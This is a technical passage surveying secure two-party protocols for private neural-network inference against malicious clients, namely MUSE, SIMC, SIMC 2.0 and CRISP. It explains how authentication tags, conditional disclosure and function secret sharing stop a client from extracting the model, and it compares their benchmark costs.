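At the same rate, one core would need more than four days to garble the 20 million AND gates of the ReLU example. The result would be about 12.5 MB instead of 640 MB, but a 100 Mbit/s connection can transmit 640 MB in under a minute. For now, BitGC makes sense only where communication is extremely scarce.

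### Why this does not make inference cheap

A single authenticated garbled circuit for the whole network would protect both parties, but the linear layers make it far too large. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 1,000 AND gates, so a network with 100 million multiplications needs about 100 billion. That is 3.2 TB per inference with half-gates and about 3.8 TB with the second 2023 variant.

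Malicious security adds only 18% with authenticated garbling, but the baseline is already impractically large for inference. Even a sevenfold saving from tensor gates would leave roughly half a terabyte, whereas DELPHI needs about 350 MB online for ResNet-32.

Garbling arithmetic directly could narrow this gap. *Dishonest Majority Multi-Party Arithmetic Garbling with Constant Rate* (Gu, Li and Shi, 2026) presents a maliciously secure protocol that garbles operations on integers instead of individual bits. For matrix-vector products, it used 101 to 247 times less communication than comparable Boolean protocols and ran 4.4 to 10.7 times faster, including the conversion of the output to bits. Speed improved less than communication, which suggests that computation becomes the bottleneck. The protocol also relies on a number-theoretic assumption that ordinary garbling doesn't need.

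The other option is to use authenticated garbling only for the ReLUs and keep homomorphic encryption for the linear layers. But the tags only cover values from the circuit's input wires onward, so a client can still enter a false y. If the client masks the bits of the false y correctly, every tag in the circuit is valid and the extraction attack still works.

To prevent the client from entering a different number into the circuit, the protocol must link the circuit's input bits to the number the client received from the linear layer. If that number carries a SPDZ-style tag, the circuit could recompute the tag and compare. For 41-bit numbers, the required multiplication by the secret key takes about 1,700 AND gates, more than eight times as many as the ReLU itself. Alternatively, the parties can prepare random bits that they hold both as authenticated bits and as authenticated arithmetic shares,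 and use them to convert one form into the other. They then have to check that both forms contain the same bit.

The homomorphic step also needs protection. Decrypting Enc(Lr + s) gives the client a share without a tag. To produce tags, the server must also multiply by a secret key under encryption, and a client that distrusts the server needs evidence that the server used the right matrix.

When only the client might cheat, the server can garble an ordinary circuit, and the protocol needs to authenticate only the client's inputs to the circuit.

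## MUSE: hardening a DELPHI-style protocol against the client

In MUSE, the server attaches SPDZ-style tags to the client's numbers during preprocessing, and the client gets wire labels only for numbers with valid tags. MUSE can keep DELPHI's garbled circuits and a similar online phase because Srinivasan and colleagues assume that only the client may cheat.

### The case for trusting the server

The operator of a service has a reputation to protect, but its many clients can stay anonymous. All the clients use the same model, so one dishonest client is enough to leak it.

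*Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a credit-scoring company. An online shop wants to know whether a new customer who asks to pay by invoice is likely to pay, but privacy law may prevent it from sharing the customer's details. The scoring company sells access to its model, so one client that extracts the model could threaten its business. Brüggemann and colleagues trust the company to follow the protocol because it has an established reputation and, as a provider of security services, can protect itself well against break-ins.

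MUSE also argues that full malicious security uses extra time and communication to stop a server that is already assumed not to cheat. In a DELPHI-style protocol, protecting against a malicious server takes more of both than protecting against a malicious client, because the server garbles the circuits.

But a reputation deters only cheating that somebody might discover, and a client can't tell when a DELPHI server is reading its data. An employee or intruder who controls the server could also read the data without the company's knowledge. MUSE doesn't prevent either. In the credit-scoring example, the shop would be exposing its customers' data to anyone who could change the scoring company's software.

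Some applications need the opposite assumption, that the model's owner is malicious. *VerifyML* (2022) makes this assumption in a protocol for checking whether a model is fair, because the owner of an unfair model has an obvious reason to cheat. MUSE can't easily be extended to this case, because its server does all the homomorphic work alone and the client has to accept the result. *VerifyML* therefore redesigns the linear layers, but MUSE's techniques for non-linear layers still apply.

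MUSE gives the client's input the same semi-honest protection as DELPHI, but the client must take part in a much longer preprocessing phase that protects only the server's weights. MUSE is therefore best suited to services whose clients have other reasons to trust the operator, such as a contract that lets them audit its systems.

### Tags on the client's preprocessing values

The simulator in the security proof can extract r from the client's proof of plaintext knowledge for Enc(r), then compute the client's input x from its online message x + r. But this x explains the client's behaviour only if the client can't make other choices later, so the protocol must force the client to enter the real y and r₂ into the garbled circuit.

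The parties can check both numbers during preprocessing, before the client has an input, because neither number depends on x. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) describes how DELPHI's client obtains the labels for both numbers in that same phase.

The check uses tags that the server creates along with the linear layer. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC 2.0*, describe the linear layers of SIMC, which keep MUSE's design. Applied to DELPHI's preprocessing, the design works roughly as follows:

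1. The server picks a random key α and keeps it secret.
2. The client sends Enc(r) and Enc(r₂), with proofs of plaintext knowledge.
3. The server computes Enc(y) = Enc(Lr + s) as before. It also computes the tags αy and αr₂ under encryption, subtracts a random number from each and sends the three ciphertexts to the client.
4. The client decrypts y and its shares of the two tags. The server keeps the two random numbers as its own shares.

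Computing the tags requires only linearly homomorphic encryption, because the server knows α, L and s and can multiply the client's ciphertexts by them.

In SPDZ, neither party may know the key α, but in MUSE the server can hold the whole key because only the client's numbers need protection. For the same reason, the server doesn't have to prove that it used the right matrix or computed the tags correctly.

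### Wire labels only for a valid tag

The client now has a tagged y, but it could still use a different value in the OT, which hides the client's choice from the server. Revealing y would let the server check the tag, but the server knows L and s, so it could also use y to learn about r, which hides the client's input.

MUSE replaces OT with conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS), a protocol in which one party obtains another's secret only if some condition holds. Here the secrets are the wire labels, and the condition is that the client's number has a valid tag. The server doesn't learn the number, and the client doesn't learn α or any label it isn't entitled to.

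A simple version of such a protocol uses the arithmetic on shares described earlier:

1. The client splits each bit of its entry y′ into authenticated shares, one for itself and one for the server.
2. The parties put the bits back together and calculate shares of c = αy′ − αy. This difference is zero if the entry matches the tag.
3. For each bit b, with labels K₀ and K₁, they calculate shares of K₀ + b(K₁ − K₀). This equals K₀ if b is 0 and K₁ if b is 1.
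4. They add a random multiple of c to each result and reveal it to the client.

If c is zero, the client receives the correct labels. Otherwise it receives random numbers, which are useless for evaluating the circuit. The parties also have to check that each b is 0 or 1, for example by testing whether b(b − 1) is zero. Without this check, the client could enter another number and obtain a mixture of the two labels. MUSE's published code has separate parts for sharing the inputs, generating triples and running the CDS protocol, which suggests a similar structure.

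This calculation multiplies many shared values, so it needs many multiplication triples. Srinivasan and colleagues generate them 8 to 12.5 times faster than earlier techniques. The trusted server probably accounts for some of this gain. Xu and colleagues describe a procedure for the same threat model. The client sends encryptions of its shares of A and B, and the server calculates the product and all the tags. Only the client has to provide proofs. The parties don't need to sacrifice a second triple to check the first, because the server calculates the product correctly.

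### Why the garbled circuit needs no repair

MUSE's server sends one ordinary garbled circuit per ReLU, without the extra copies of cut-and-choose or the tags of authenticated garbling. Those methods protect the evaluator from an incorrectly garbled circuit, and MUSE doesn't need them because it assumes the server is semi-honest and follows the protocol.

A malicious client can't return a false result either, because the server accepts only output labels and the client would have to guess the ones it didn't obtain. Xu and colleagues call this property authenticity.

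Brüggemann and colleagues note that an ordinary two-party garbled circuit becomes secure against a malicious evaluator if the parties use an OT protocol that withstands a malicious receiver. A hybrid protocol must also ensure that the client enters only the correct y and r₂ into the circuit, which MUSE does with CDS.

In the online phase, the client sends only x + r and output labels. Altering x + r can change only x, so this phase needs no further check on the client's inputs.

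### How the extraction attack fails

In the example of the extraction attack on DELPHI, the client changed a ReLU's output from 0 to −6 by lowering two of its inputs by 10 each. With L = −3, x = 2, r = 5 and s = 4, the client's real y was −11, and its mask r₂ was 8. It entered −21 and −2 instead.

Suppose that the client tries this against MUSE, and that the parties calculate modulo 101 with α = 37. The tag of y is 37·(−11) = −407, or 98 modulo 101. If the server subtracts 60, the client's share of the tag is 38. The client could try to cheat in several ways:

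- **It enters −21 instead of −11.** The check gives c = 37·(−21) − 98 = −875, or 34 modulo 101. Since this isn't zero, the client receives random numbers instead of labels.
- **It also changes its share of the tag.** To make c zero, it would have to add 34 to its share, a number it can't calculate without α. With a 44-bit prime, which Xu and colleagues use, a guess succeeds with probability at most 2^−43.
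- **It enters the real y but −2 instead of r₂.** This check fails too, because r₂ has its own tag.
- **It encrypts a different r₂ at the start.** The server then creates a tag for the new number and also uses it to prepare the next linear layer. This changes the mask but not the value underneath.
- **It follows the protocol until it has evaluated the circuit, then returns false output labels.** Authenticity prevents this.

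A client without valid labels can't evaluate the ReLU, so it never reaches the last layer, where it would have read the weights from the output. The SEEK attack fails for the same reason.

The client can't learn anything about the weights from a failed check, because c depends on α and the client's own changes but not on L. The client also can't wait for a useful input before deciding whether to cheat, because the check happens during preprocessing.

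### Benchmarks

Srinivasan and colleagues compared MUSE with Overdrive, the generic malicious protocol, and with DELPHI. Their slides give these results for MiniONN's network on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network that many papers on private inference use as a benchmark:

| | MUSE compared with Overdrive | MUSE compared with DELPHI |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing time | about 21 times faster | about 2.2 times slower |
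| Online time | about 8.6 times faster | about 2.2 times slower |
| Preprocessing communication | – | about 20 times more |

Judging by the scales on their charts, Overdrive took up to about 2,500 seconds for preprocessing and 70 seconds online. This implies that MUSE took at most about two minutes for preprocessing and 8 seconds online, while DELPHI took less than a minute for preprocessing and about 4 seconds online.

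According to the abstract, MUSE's online phase took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as that of the equivalent semi-honest protocol across the benchmarks and used 1.4 times as much communication. Compared with earlier protocols that withstand malicious clients, MUSE was 13.4 to 21 times faster overall and used 2 to 3.6 times less communication. Srinivasan and colleagues report a 4.6-fold reduction in communication in their slides, perhaps because they measured a different part of the protocol.

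Overdrive protects both parties, so some of MUSE's advantage over it comes from offering the client less protection. Overdrive is also an easy baseline because it is a general-purpose protocol, not designed for neural networks. Comparing MUSE with DELPHI isolates the overhead of the upgrade better, since the two protocols have the same structure.

The published experiments cover two networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and the MiniONN network for CIFAR-10. The client and server run on separate machines, and each part of the protocol uses two to eight processor threads. Srinivasan and colleagues provide separate programs for the linear layers, garbling, triples, input sharing, CDS and the online phase. Experiments on the complete protocol are in another branch, which still has bugs. The overall times therefore seem to be sums of separate measurements, and a complete run could be slower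 if the parts compete for processors or bandwidth.

The prototype isn't safe to use in a real service. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that they haven't fully implemented several components needed for full security and that the code hasn't had a careful review. They don't name the incomplete components, but they say that these don't affect the benchmarks. Even if the timings are accurate, an operator who ran this code couldn't be sure that it stops the extraction attack, because one missing check on the client could allow it.

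### Where the extra communication comes from

Xu and colleagues report that almost 99% of MUSE's communication comes from the non-linear layers. Most of the increase over DELPHI must come from checking the client's inputs and giving the client the input labels, because both protocols use ordinary garbled circuits of similar size.

In DELPHI, transferring the labels for the client's inputs is a minor part of the protocol. *CryptoNite* (2021) gives an example in which the client stores 5.3 GB of garbled circuits but only 342 MB of these labels. DELPHI transfers them with one OT per input bit, which requires little communication. In the simple CDS protocol above, each bit requires at least three multiplications of shared values, because a 128-bit label doesn't fit into a 44-bit number and the parties have to split it into three pieces and multiply each by the bit. Two 44-bit inputs therefore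 take at least 264 multiplications per ReLU, or about 26 million triples for a network with 100,000 ReLUs. To make each triple, the parties exchange several encrypted numbers, which are much larger than the numbers inside them.

Estimates of MUSE's total communication vary. A formula from Xu and colleagues gives about 200 KB per ReLU. They also say that SIMC needs 11.92 KB per ReLU and uses at least 28 times less communication than MUSE for activation functions, which implies more than 330 KB per ReLU for MUSE. At these rates, 100,000 ReLUs would take 20 to 33 GB, compared with 640 MB for the garbled circuits alone.

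Reports of MUSE's overhead differ widely because of this traffic. Fang and colleagues put its computation and communication at about 15 times DELPHI's, while the MUSE team measured a preprocessing time 2.2 times DELPHI's. The smaller factor is plausible only on a fast network. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection, sending 20 to 33 GB would take 27 to 44 minutes, whereas DELPHI would need about two minutes if it sent a twentieth as much.

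The client has to store only some of this data until it makes a query. The parties use up the triples during preprocessing, so the client keeps only its circuits, labels and masks, much as in DELPHI. But each garbled circuit works for only one input, so the parties have to repeat the whole exchange for every prediction.

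## SIMC and SIMC 2.0: cheaper authentication of the ReLU layers

MUSE checks the client's numbers before it releases any wire labels, and it computes shares of those labels bit by bit with multiplication triples, which is why the non-linear layers account for almost 99% of its communication. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reverses the order. The client gets its labels through ordinary oblivious transfer and runs the garbled circuit on whatever number it entered. The circuit's output labels then produce new tags, which the server compares with the tags from the linear layers before it releases the prediction.

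### Output labels as one-time keys

After a linear layer, the parties hold shares of its output s and of the tag αs. The next linear layer needs shares of t = ReLU(s) and of its tag αt. SIMC's garbled circuit outputs only the bits of s and t, and the parties derive the tags from the labels on those output wires. This avoids multiplying by α inside the circuit, which would take many more AND gates than the ReLU does.

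Fang and colleagues set out the protocol in full. For the tag on s, it works as follows:

1. The server garbles a circuit that adds the two shares of s and outputs the bits of s and t. The client evaluates it and ends up with one label for each output bit.
2. For each bit of s, the server picks a random number v. It encrypts v under the label for 0 and v + α under the label for 1, and sends both ciphertexts.
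3. The client has only one of the two labels, so it obtains v if the bit is 0 and v + α if the bit is 1. The server keeps −v. Together, the two numbers add up to α times the bit.
4. Each party multiplies its number for the lowest bit by 1, for the next bit by 2, then by 4 and so on, and adds up the results. The two totals are shares of αs.

For example, let s = 6 (110 in binary) and α = 37, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Suppose the server picks 15, 50 and 70 for the three bits, starting with the lowest. The client decrypts 15, 50 + 37 = 87 and 70 + 37 = 107 ≡ 6. Its share is 15 + 2·87 + 4·6 = 213 ≡ 11, and the server's share is −(15 + 2·50 + 4·70) = −395 ≡ 9. The shares add up to 20, which is 37·6 modulo 101.

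The encryption XORs the message with part of the label, which is secure because each label encrypts only one message. For the bits of t, each message consists of two numbers. Between the messages for 0 and 1, the first numbers differ by 1, which gives the parties shares of t, and the second numbers differ by α, which gives them shares of αt. Two 44-bit numbers fit easily into a 128-bit label.

The client must not learn which bit its label represents, because s and t are intermediate values of the network. The client uses one bit of the label, the position bit, to choose which of the two ciphertexts to decrypt, and the server assigns the position bits at random. Fang and colleagues later criticised this step because some optimisations of garbled circuits remove the position bits or reveal them.

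### One check before the prediction

The client can still enter a false share of s into the circuit. It can also encrypt false shares of t or αt for the next linear layer. Xu and colleagues describe two tests that detect these false shares.

The first test compares two tags on s, one from the linear layer and one from the circuit's output labels. In the earlier extraction attack example, the client adds 10 to its share to turn −6 into 4. The linear layer's tag is 81, but the tag from the circuit's labels is 47, so the test fails.

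The second test checks the input to the next linear layer, t, which the client and server supply with a tag d. The server computes α³t − α²d under encryption. This equals α²(αt − d), so it is zero if the tag is correct. If the client subtracts 10 from its share of t after the ReLU, as the attack requires, the tag no longer matches and this test fails too.

The second test also prevents a selective failure. Suppose the client leaves t unchanged and adds 1 to its share of d. A layer with weight L turns this into an error of L in the next tag. With the first test alone, the protocol would abort unless L were zero, so the client would learn whether L is zero. The second test fails whatever L is, because it compares t and d before the multiplication.

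The parties combine the tests for all the layers into one. The server picks random coefficients, the client sends its share of the weighted sum, and the server adds its own. If the result is zero, the server sends its share of the prediction. Otherwise it aborts. Until the server sends that share, the client sees only random-looking shares and labels, so the server can safely let it run the whole network on false values.

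Fang and colleagues, who use the same kind of check in CRISP, write out the weighted sum for a cheating client. It is a polynomial in α of degree at most three, since the client's errors are multiplied by different powers of α. Modulo a prime p, such a polynomial has at most three roots unless all its coefficients are zero, and the probability that they are all zero is about 1/p. A cheating client therefore passes with probability at most about 4/p, or 2^−41 for a 44-bit prime.

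### The communication for one ReLU

Xu and colleagues give a formula for each protocol's communication per ReLU. The table applies these formulas with λ = 128 and k = 44, the values used in SIMC.

| | MUSE | SIMC | SIMC 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2dλ + 190kλ + 232k² | 2cλ + 4kλ + 6k² | 2eλ + 4kλ + 6k² + 2k |
| AND gates | d (not given) | c = 249 | e = 161 |
| Garbled circuit | – | 63,744 bits | 41,216 bits |
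| Everything else | 1,519,232 bits | 34,144 bits | 34,232 bits |
| Total | – | 97,888 bits | 75,448 bits |

The first term in SIMC's formula is the garbled circuit, at 2λ bits per AND gate. The second is the input labels, which take about 3λ bits of oblivious transfer for each of the client's k input bits and one λ-bit label for each of the server's. The third is the ciphertexts. For each bit position, the server sends two k-bit ciphertexts for the tag on s and two 2k-bit ciphertexts for t and its tag, for a total of 6k² bits over k positions.

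Outside the garbled circuit, SIMC sends about 44 times less data than MUSE. The reduction for the whole ReLU is smaller, 28 to 33 times according to Xu and colleagues, because both protocols also send the garbled circuit and SIMC does little to shrink it.

The circuits alone don't explain the 28-fold saving. If MUSE's circuit also had 249 gates, the formulas would give only a 16-fold saving. A 28-fold saving would require MUSE to send about 2.7 million bits per ReLU, but its formula gives 1.58 million for a circuit of that size. Fang and colleagues describe MUSE's formula as a minimum, so the reported saving probably reflects measured traffic that includes more than the formula counts.

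For a network with 100,000 ReLUs, SIMC's formula gives about 1.2 GB, compared with the 20 to 33 GB estimated for MUSE.

### SIMC against MUSE

Chandran and colleagues tested SIMC on MUSE's two benchmarks, the small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. SIMC used 23 to 29 times less communication than MUSE and was up to 11.4 times faster. Its ReLU protocol alone was up to 43 times faster.

The overall speedup is much smaller because SIMC keeps MUSE's linear layers. In these layers the server multiplies its matrix by both the encrypted values and their encrypted tags, which takes about twice as much homomorphic computation as a semi-honest protocol. The overall communication saving is consistent with the 99% figure. If linear layers make up 1% of MUSE's traffic and the other 99% shrinks by a factor of 28 to 33, the total shrinks by a factor of 22 to 25.

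SIMC's *Artifact Appendix* explains how to reproduce these results. One program runs the fully connected layers, another the convolutions, and others the ReLUs and average pooling. As with MUSE, the total time and traffic are sums of these separate measurements, and the code is a proof-of-concept prototype.

Basic SIMC does most of its work after the client has chosen its input. A variant called SIMC++ moves most of the cryptography into preprocessing, as DELPHI and MUSE do. Its online phase has the same overhead as MUSE's, so the client waits just as long for a prediction, but preprocessing uses far less data.

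### SIMC 2.0: only the sign in the circuit

Once the ReLU's tags no longer dominate the protocol's resource use, the circuit itself and the linear layers become worth improving. Xu and colleagues improve both in SIMC 2.0, which keeps SIMC's threat model.

The ReLU of a number s is s times its sign, where the sign is 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. SIMC 2.0's circuit outputs the bits of s and the sign, and leaves out the step that selects between s and zero. The parties convert the output labels into authenticated shares of the sign, then multiply the sign by s using an authenticated multiplication triple. SIMC had removed the need for triples in the ReLU, but SIMC 2.0 brings one back to reduce the number of AND gates.

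Xu and colleagues say that this cuts the circuit by about two thirds, but their own gate counts, 249 and 161, show a reduction of 35%. The communication per ReLU falls by 23%, from 11.92 to 9.21 KB. It could probably fall further, because the communication formula still has the term 6k², as though the sign had k bits. Encrypting the shares for a single sign bit would take 4k bits instead of 4k², saving almost another kilobyte.

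The formula leaves out preparing the triple, which adds little per ReLU because each ciphertext can hold 4,096 numbers and so serve many triples at once.

Multiplying with a triple gives the client a new way to cheat. When the parties open s − A, the client can shift this number by δ, which changes the product from s·sign(s) to (s + δ)·sign(s). The tag changes to match, so neither of the two tests detects the error. If s is positive, the client has added a number of its choice to the next layer's input and could use it to learn that layer's weights. The parties must therefore also check the opened numbers against their tags, as in SPDZ. Xu and colleagues list only the two earlier tests in their overview of the consistency check, so implementers should make sure this one is included.

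### Moving the rotations out of the encryption

The larger gains come from the linear layers. The homomorphic encryption in these protocols packs thousands of numbers into the slots of one ciphertext and adds or multiplies all the slots at once. A dot product also requires summing the slots within a single ciphertext, which the encryption can't do directly. The server has to rotate the ciphertext, moving each number to another slot, and add the rotated copy to the original. Rotations are much slower than additions or than multiplications by known numbers.

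Suppose four ciphertext slots contain the products 6, 10, 3 and 1, whose sum is 20. With GAZELLE's method, which SIMC inherited through DELPHI and MUSE, the server rotates the ciphertext by two slots and adds, then rotates by one slot and adds. In SIMC 2.0, the server subtracts a random number from each slot and returns the ciphertext without rotating it. The client decrypts the four masked products and adds them, and the server adds its four random numbers. The two totals are additive shares of 20. The parties need only shares of the sum, so they can do these additions on unencrypted numbers.

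For a matrix with n_o rows and n_i columns and a ciphertext with n slots, GAZELLE's method takes log₂(n/n_o) + n_i·n_o/n − 1 rotations. SIMC 2.0 takes l − 1 rotations, where the server chooses l. A smaller l means fewer rotations but more ciphertexts to return. In their tests, Xu and colleagues chose l so that both protocols returned a single ciphertext.

For convolutions, SIMC 2.0 first adds up the partial results that need the same rotation and then rotates the sum once. This helps most when a layer has many input channels and small filters:

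| Operation (local network) | Rotations, SIMC | Rotations, SIMC 2.0 | Time, SIMC | Time, SIMC 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×4096 matrix times vector | 12 | 0 | 14.4 ms | 1.6 ms |
| 32×128 matrix times vector | 7 | 0 | 10.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Convolution, 2,048 channels, 1×1 filters | 61,140 | 480 | 79.9 s | 4.6 s |
| Convolution, 2,048 channels, 5×5 filters | 10,752 | 3,132 | 41.3 s | 24.3 s |

Xu and colleagues also ran tests between a local computer and an Amazon server, over a connection with a bandwidth of 963 Mbit/s and a delay of about 14 milliseconds. The gain on matrix products fell to 1.2 to 1.4 times because waiting for messages now took up most of the time. The gains on large convolutions hardly changed.

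Their tests on complete networks, all with CIFAR-10 images, give SIMC's figure first and SIMC 2.0's second:

| Network | Local | Amazon server | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81 / 35 s | 86 / 48 s | 0.42 / 0.29 GB |
| VGG-16 | 72 / 35 s | 98 / 54 s | 5.8 / 4.1 GB |
| ResNet-18 | 77 / 35 s | 118 / 66 s | 4.3 / 3.0 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 435 / 111 s | 684 / 296 s | 29.5 / 21.0 GB |
| ResNet-101 | 802 / 187 s | 1,195 / 478 s | 46.1 / 31.9 GB |

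SIMC 2.0 was 2.1 to 4.3 times faster on the local network and 1.8 to 2.5 times faster with the Amazon server. On a small network of fully connected layers for MNIST, the time fell only from 0.14 to 0.11 seconds.

The traffic in the table falls by 29% to 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the 23% saving per ReLU, since the linear layers send as much data as before and should make the overall saving smaller. On ordinary connections, the traffic limits the benefit of faster linear layers. At 100 Mbit/s, just sending the data for one ResNet-50 prediction would take about 39 minutes with SIMC and 28 minutes with SIMC 2.0, so most of the fourfold gain would disappear.

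### Which semi-honest cost?

The full title of the SIMC paper includes the claim of security against malicious clients "at Semi-Honest Cost". According to its abstract, SIMC beats the state-of-the-art semi-honest system, which the abstract doesn't name. That system is most probably DELPHI, which MUSE extended and used as its semi-honest baseline.

SIMC can beat DELPHI despite its stronger security because its method of producing tags also splits the result into shares, which DELPHI does inside the garbled circuit. DELPHI's circuit splits the result by adding the client's mask r₂ to it. Modulo a 44-bit prime, this addition takes about 130 AND gates, or 34,000 bits of garbled circuit, and the client needs another 17,000 bits of oblivious transfer to obtain the labels for r₂. In SIMC, the random numbers in the ciphertexts split the result, so the circuit needs no mask. The ciphertexts take 11,616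 bits and also provide the tags.

This advantage applies to the preprocessing and online phases combined. SIMC++ has the same online phase as MUSE, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues found takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as that of its semi-honest equivalent. The upgrade therefore still noticeably slows inference for a client who has finished preprocessing.

DELPHI was also no longer the most efficient semi-honest baseline. *CrypTFlow2* (2020), which Chandran and Gupta co-wrote two years before SIMC, replaced garbled circuits with a special comparison protocol. It was the first two-party system with reported results on networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs, and its tests included a transatlantic connection. According to Fang and colleagues, it uses 8 to 18 times less computation and at least 7 times less communication than garbled circuits.

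According to the published formula, CrypTFlow2 sends (λ + 18)k bits for a ReLU on k-bit numbers, or about 6,400 bits when k is 44. SIMC sends 15 times as much and SIMC 2.0 almost 12 times as much. For 100,000 ReLUs, that is about 80 MB for CrypTFlow2, 1.2 GB for SIMC and 0.94 GB for SIMC 2.0. However, CrypTFlow2 needs more rounds of messages, and the number of rounds grows with k, whereas a garbled circuit needs only two.

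Cheetah, which Huang and colleagues presented at the same 2022 conference as SIMC, improved the semi-honest baseline again. It encodes matrices so that the homomorphic products need no rotations, and it reduces the communication for comparisons with a newer form of oblivious transfer. SIMC 2.0 therefore improves on SIMC by using fewer rotations, but it doesn't improve on the best semi-honest linear layers. Xu and colleagues compare their complete networks only with SIMC, so their results don't show how much slower SIMC 2.0 is than a current semi-honest system.

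These faster comparison protocols are hard to upgrade to malicious security because they save communication by doing without wire labels. In CrypTFlow2, the parties split their numbers into blocks of a few bits. For each block, one party prepares a small table of masked bits that encode whether its block is smaller than the other party's and whether the two are equal. The other party selects an entry through oblivious transfer. The parties then hold the results as secret-shared bits and combine those of neighbouring blocks in a tree of AND gates until one bit remains.

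A malicious client could select an entry that doesn't match its real number, or flip its share of any bit in the tree. The server wouldn't notice, because each share is a single random bit. In a garbled circuit, the client would have to guess a 128-bit label to make the same change, so the labels authenticate every intermediate bit against the client without extra messages.

To get the same protection in CrypTFlow2, the parties would have to bind each selection to the client's actual number, attach a tag of about 40 bits to every shared bit, and use authenticated triples for the AND gates. Fang and colleagues conclude that these changes would greatly increase computation and communication, so CrypTFlow2 would lose much of its efficiency advantage over SIMC.

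## CRISP: replacing garbled circuits with function secret sharing

A ReLU in SIMC takes about 12 KB of communication, mostly for a garbled circuit. In CRISP, Fang and colleagues replace the circuit with function secret sharing (FSS). For a ReLU on 32-bit numbers, the parties exchange 64 bits online and do the rest locally, using keys prepared in advance. Like SIMC, CRISP assumes a malicious client and a semi-honest server, and runs a single check before the server releases the prediction.

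### Comparing a masked number

Function secret sharing (FSS) splits a function f into two keys, one for each party. Each key alone hides f, but if both parties evaluate their keys on the same public input, their outputs add up to f's value at that input. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai (2019), in *Secure Computation with Preprocessing via Function Secret Sharing*, used FSS to build a general method for secure computation. The parties reveal a private number x only as x + r, where r is a random mask that neither knows. The keys have r built in, so evaluating them on x + r corrects for the mask without revealing it.

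For the ReLU, the hidden function compares x + r with r, a comparison that SPDZ-style protocols do in a Boolean circuit. The keys give the parties shares of two coefficients, which are (1, −r) if x is positive and (0, 0) otherwise. Each party multiplies its share of the first coefficient by x + r and adds its share of the second. The two results add up to (x + r) − r = x if x is positive and to 0 otherwise.

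Suppose x = 6 and r = 100, so the parties reveal 106. The client's key might give the coefficients 15 and −40, and the server's key −14 and −60. The first coefficients add up to 1 and the second to −100. The client computes 15·106 − 40 = 1550 and the server computes −14·106 − 60 = −1544, which are shares of 6. If x is −6, the parties reveal 94, and the first coefficients add up to zero, as do the second, so the parties get shares of 0.

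A comparison key consists of a random seed and one correction for each bit of the input. Each party uses AES to expand its seed, following x + r bit by bit and applying the corrections. The two parties' results add up to zero on one side of the threshold and to the chosen coefficients on the other.

CRISP's comparison gives the wrong answer when x + r wraps around the modulus. With 32-bit numbers and values around 2^20, this happens about once in 4,096 ReLUs. *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, 2020) presents an exact ReLU that also needs only one comparison key.

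### Tags from a second key

CRISP computes the tag on the ReLU's output using a second key for the same comparison, which has coefficients (α, −αr) instead of (1, −r). With α = 37, r = 100 and x = 6, the public number x + r is 106, and the second key gives 37·106 − 3700 = 222, which is 37·6. Both keys use the same public number, so the second needs no extra online traffic. Boyle and colleagues had proposed evaluating both f and αf to protect FSS protocols against malicious parties.

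Computing the tag on the input doesn't require a comparison. The parties hold shares of α and αr from preprocessing, so they can compute the tag as α(x + r) − αr = αx. For x = −6, the tag is 37·94 − 3700 = −222.

In the extraction attack, the client adds 10 to its share of −6, so the parties reveal 104 instead of 94. The ReLU returns 4, and the input's tag becomes 37·104 − 3700 = 148. The linear layer produced the tag −222, so the final check fails.

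Boyle and colleagues also check that neither party has changed its share of α, because otherwise an abort could reveal whether all the values in the computation are zero. Fang and colleagues omit this check, arguing that a layer's parameters are very unlikely to all be zero. A better justification seems to be that CRISP's server knows α, and the client multiplies its share of α only by the public number x + r. A false share therefore shifts the tag by an amount the client already knows, so the client learns nothing from an abort.

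### Values and tags in one ciphertext

SIMC's server multiplies its matrix by the encrypted values and again by their encrypted tags. CRISP combines the two products by using CKKS, whose ciphertexts can hold complex numbers. It puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. Since the weights are real numbers, one multiplication gives both results:

W(v + αv·j) = Wv + αWv·j,

where j is the imaginary unit. For a weight of −3 and an input of 2, the server multiplies 2 + 74j by −3 and gets −6 − 222j. If the layer has a bias B, the server adds B + αB·j, which it can prepare in advance.

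On a fully connected layer of the MNIST network, this reduced the time from 0.65 to 0.49 seconds with polynomials of 8,192 coefficients, and from 4.66 to 1.52 seconds with 16,384. Halving the number of products can make the layer at most twice as fast, so other differences between the implementations probably contributed to the second result.

Traffic hardly changed, because both protocols send five ciphertexts per layer. But Fang and colleagues calculate that CKKS halves the storage for ciphertexts. They assume 8,192 values per ciphertext in both schemes, but a SIMC ciphertext of the same size can hold 16,384 integers, enough for the values and their tags.

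### Benchmarks against SIMC

Fang and colleagues tested CRISP on the two small networks that MUSE and SIMC used:

| Network and phase | Traffic, SIMC | Traffic, CRISP | Time, SIMC | Time, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, preprocessing | 266 MB | 5 MB | 4.3 s | 1.5 s |
| MNIST, online | 174 MB | 49 MB | 8.3 s | 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessing | 4,063 MB | 78 MB | 32.8 s | 16.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, online | 2,244 MB | 136 MB | 34.5 s | 22.4 s |

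The abstract's figures of up to 94% less communication and up to 43% lower latency both describe the online phase, but they come from different networks. Communication fell by 94% and latency by 35% for CIFAR-10, compared with 72% and 43% for MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, ReLU traffic fell from 2,109 MB to 1.4 MB, while the linear layers used 135 MB in both protocols. Most of the time saved came from the linear layers, which took 20.9 seconds instead of 32.4, while the ReLUs took 1.6 seconds instead of 2.1. In separate tests, CRISP's speed advantage on ReLUs shrank as their number grew, because each one requires local computation and an exchange in both directions.

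The tests used a single Apple M1 Pro processor and a local network, and measured each component separately. CRISP's advantage would be greater on a slow connection. At 100 Mbit/s, sending the online data for CIFAR-10 would take three minutes with SIMC and 11 seconds with CRISP.

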